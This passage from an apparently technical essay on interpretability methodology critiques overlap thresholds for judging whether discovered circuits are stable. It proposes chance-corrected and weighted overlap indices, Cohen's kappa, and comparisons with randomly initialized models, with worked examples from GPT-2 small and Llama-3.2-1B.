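The threshold allows fewer differences between small circuits than between large ones. Two 7-edge circuits that differ by one replaced edge have an index of 0.75 and fail, while two 1,000-edge circuits can differ by 111 replaced edges and still reach 0.8. When the circuits differ in size, the index can't exceed the smaller size divided by the larger. This limit explains much of the low overlap in Mahale's grid, where the median index was 0.04. The published circuit sizes range from 10 to 10,000 edges and imply that one circuit was at least 25 times as large as the other in 47% of all pairs. Those pairs could not have an index above 0.04, whichever edges they contained.

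A researcher can also pass by adding more prompts of the same kind. If the number of exchanged edges is proportional to the standard error, raising the index from 0.67 (the value for GPT-2 small on IOI) to 0.8 would take about three times as many prompts. These could all come from the original templates, so passing doesn't show whether the result holds for other sentences.

The threshold also favors circuits that are stable but wrong. On fresh datasets, for example, the subject-verb agreement circuits of Llama-3.2-1B had an overlap of 0.80 but an error of 0.77.

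The CV of the circuit error doesn't solve this problem, because it tends to be lowest for the worst circuits. For a circuit error of p on n independent prompts, the expected CV is √((1 − p)/(pn)), which falls as p rises. In the bootstrap experiment, the Llama-3.2-1B circuits for SVA had an error of 0.80 and a CV of 0.04, while GPT-2 small's circuits for IOI had an error of 0.11 and a CV of 0.24. Reporting the average error with its standard error would be more informative.

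### Repairing the index

One possible repair is to correct the index for chance. If J₀ is the overlap expected between two random circuits of the same size, the corrected index is

(J − J₀)/(1 − J₀),

which is 0 for chance overlap and 1 for identical circuits. For 100-edge circuits in GPT-2 small, J₀ is only 0.0015, so the correction changes almost nothing. It matters for large circuits. Two random selections of 10,000 edges have an expected index of 0.18, and two random selections of 89% of the edges would reach 0.8. Comparing circuits of equal size, over a range of sizes as Wu and colleagues do, also removes the penalty for different sizes.

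A weighted overlap could reveal a stable core that the ordinary index misses. For each edge, it takes the absolute scores in the two circuits, counting an edge outside a circuit as zero, and then divides the sum of the smaller scores by the sum of the larger ones. Suppose two 10-edge circuits share five edges with scores of 1.0, and each has five others with scores of 0.1. The ordinary index is 5/15 = 0.33, while the weighted index is 5.0/6.0 = 0.83. But if the scores are approximate, their errors also distort the weights, and one very large score can keep the index high even when several edges that the circuit needs are lost. It is therefore best to report both versions.

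Measures of functional agreement need a correction for chance too. If two circuits each give the right answer on 80% of prompts and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 68% of prompts. Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement and rescales the result in the same way as the corrected index. Mahale found that pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of prompts but had a kappa of 0.015, and concluded that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable. However, a third of the circuits had just 10 edges, and accuracy at the smallest sizes was about 51%. Circuits that guess also have a kappa near zero, so a low value is evidence of different mechanisms only when both circuits reproduce the behaviour.

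### Comparing with random models

None of these repairs shows whether the pipeline would also find a stable circuit where no mechanism exists. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues propose checking this by running the full analysis on versions of the model with random weights and comparing the results. The title refers to an equivalent check in brain imaging, a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs to a dead salmon in a scanner and a standard analysis without correction for multiple comparisons found apparent responses.

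Let T be a measure of how good the explanation is, and B the number of random models. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random models with T at least as high as the real model's) / (B + 1).

With 20 random models, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. If two of them do as well as the trained model, p is 3/21, or 0.14.

Comparing a trained model with randomly initialized versions of it can change a study's conclusion. In one study, researchers trained simple classifiers to detect positive or negative sentiment from the activations of BERT, an earlier language model. The classifiers did better than random guessing at every layer, but the difference between them and classifiers trained on 100 randomly initialized versions of BERT was not statistically significant at any layer.

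For circuits, T could be the average overlap between resampled circuits at a fixed size. A random network also has fixed weights, so some edges may have larger effects than others on almost every prompt. If its circuits also reach an overlap of 0.8, that threshold can't distinguish a learned mechanism from a stable ranking of edges in an untrained network. Faithfulness is a poor choice for T because a random model's outputs hardly differ between clean and corrupted prompts, so the denominator of the faithfulness score is close to zero.

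Comparison with a fully randomized model is an easy test to pass, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges. Reinitializing only one block of layers, or using a partially trained version of the model, gives a harder test. Each comparison tests something different. For example, running the pipeline on a partially trained model that can't yet do IOI would show whether it finds equally stable circuits before the behaviour appears.

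Random circuits in the trained model are a different baseline, which tests whether the selected edges are better than an arbitrary selection. Shi and colleagues warn that their own tests of this kind are sensitive to how researchers measure circuit size. In Mahale's results, comparing only circuits of equal size reversed the outcome. Over the whole grid, statements based on random circuits of matching sizes differed in 68% of pairs, compared with 73% for the discovered circuits, so the discovered circuits appeared less stable. But random circuits with 1,000 or more edges touch every attention head and MLP, so they all lead to the same statement. Among circuits of equal size, the statements differed in 42% of pairs for random circuits and 27% for discovered ones.
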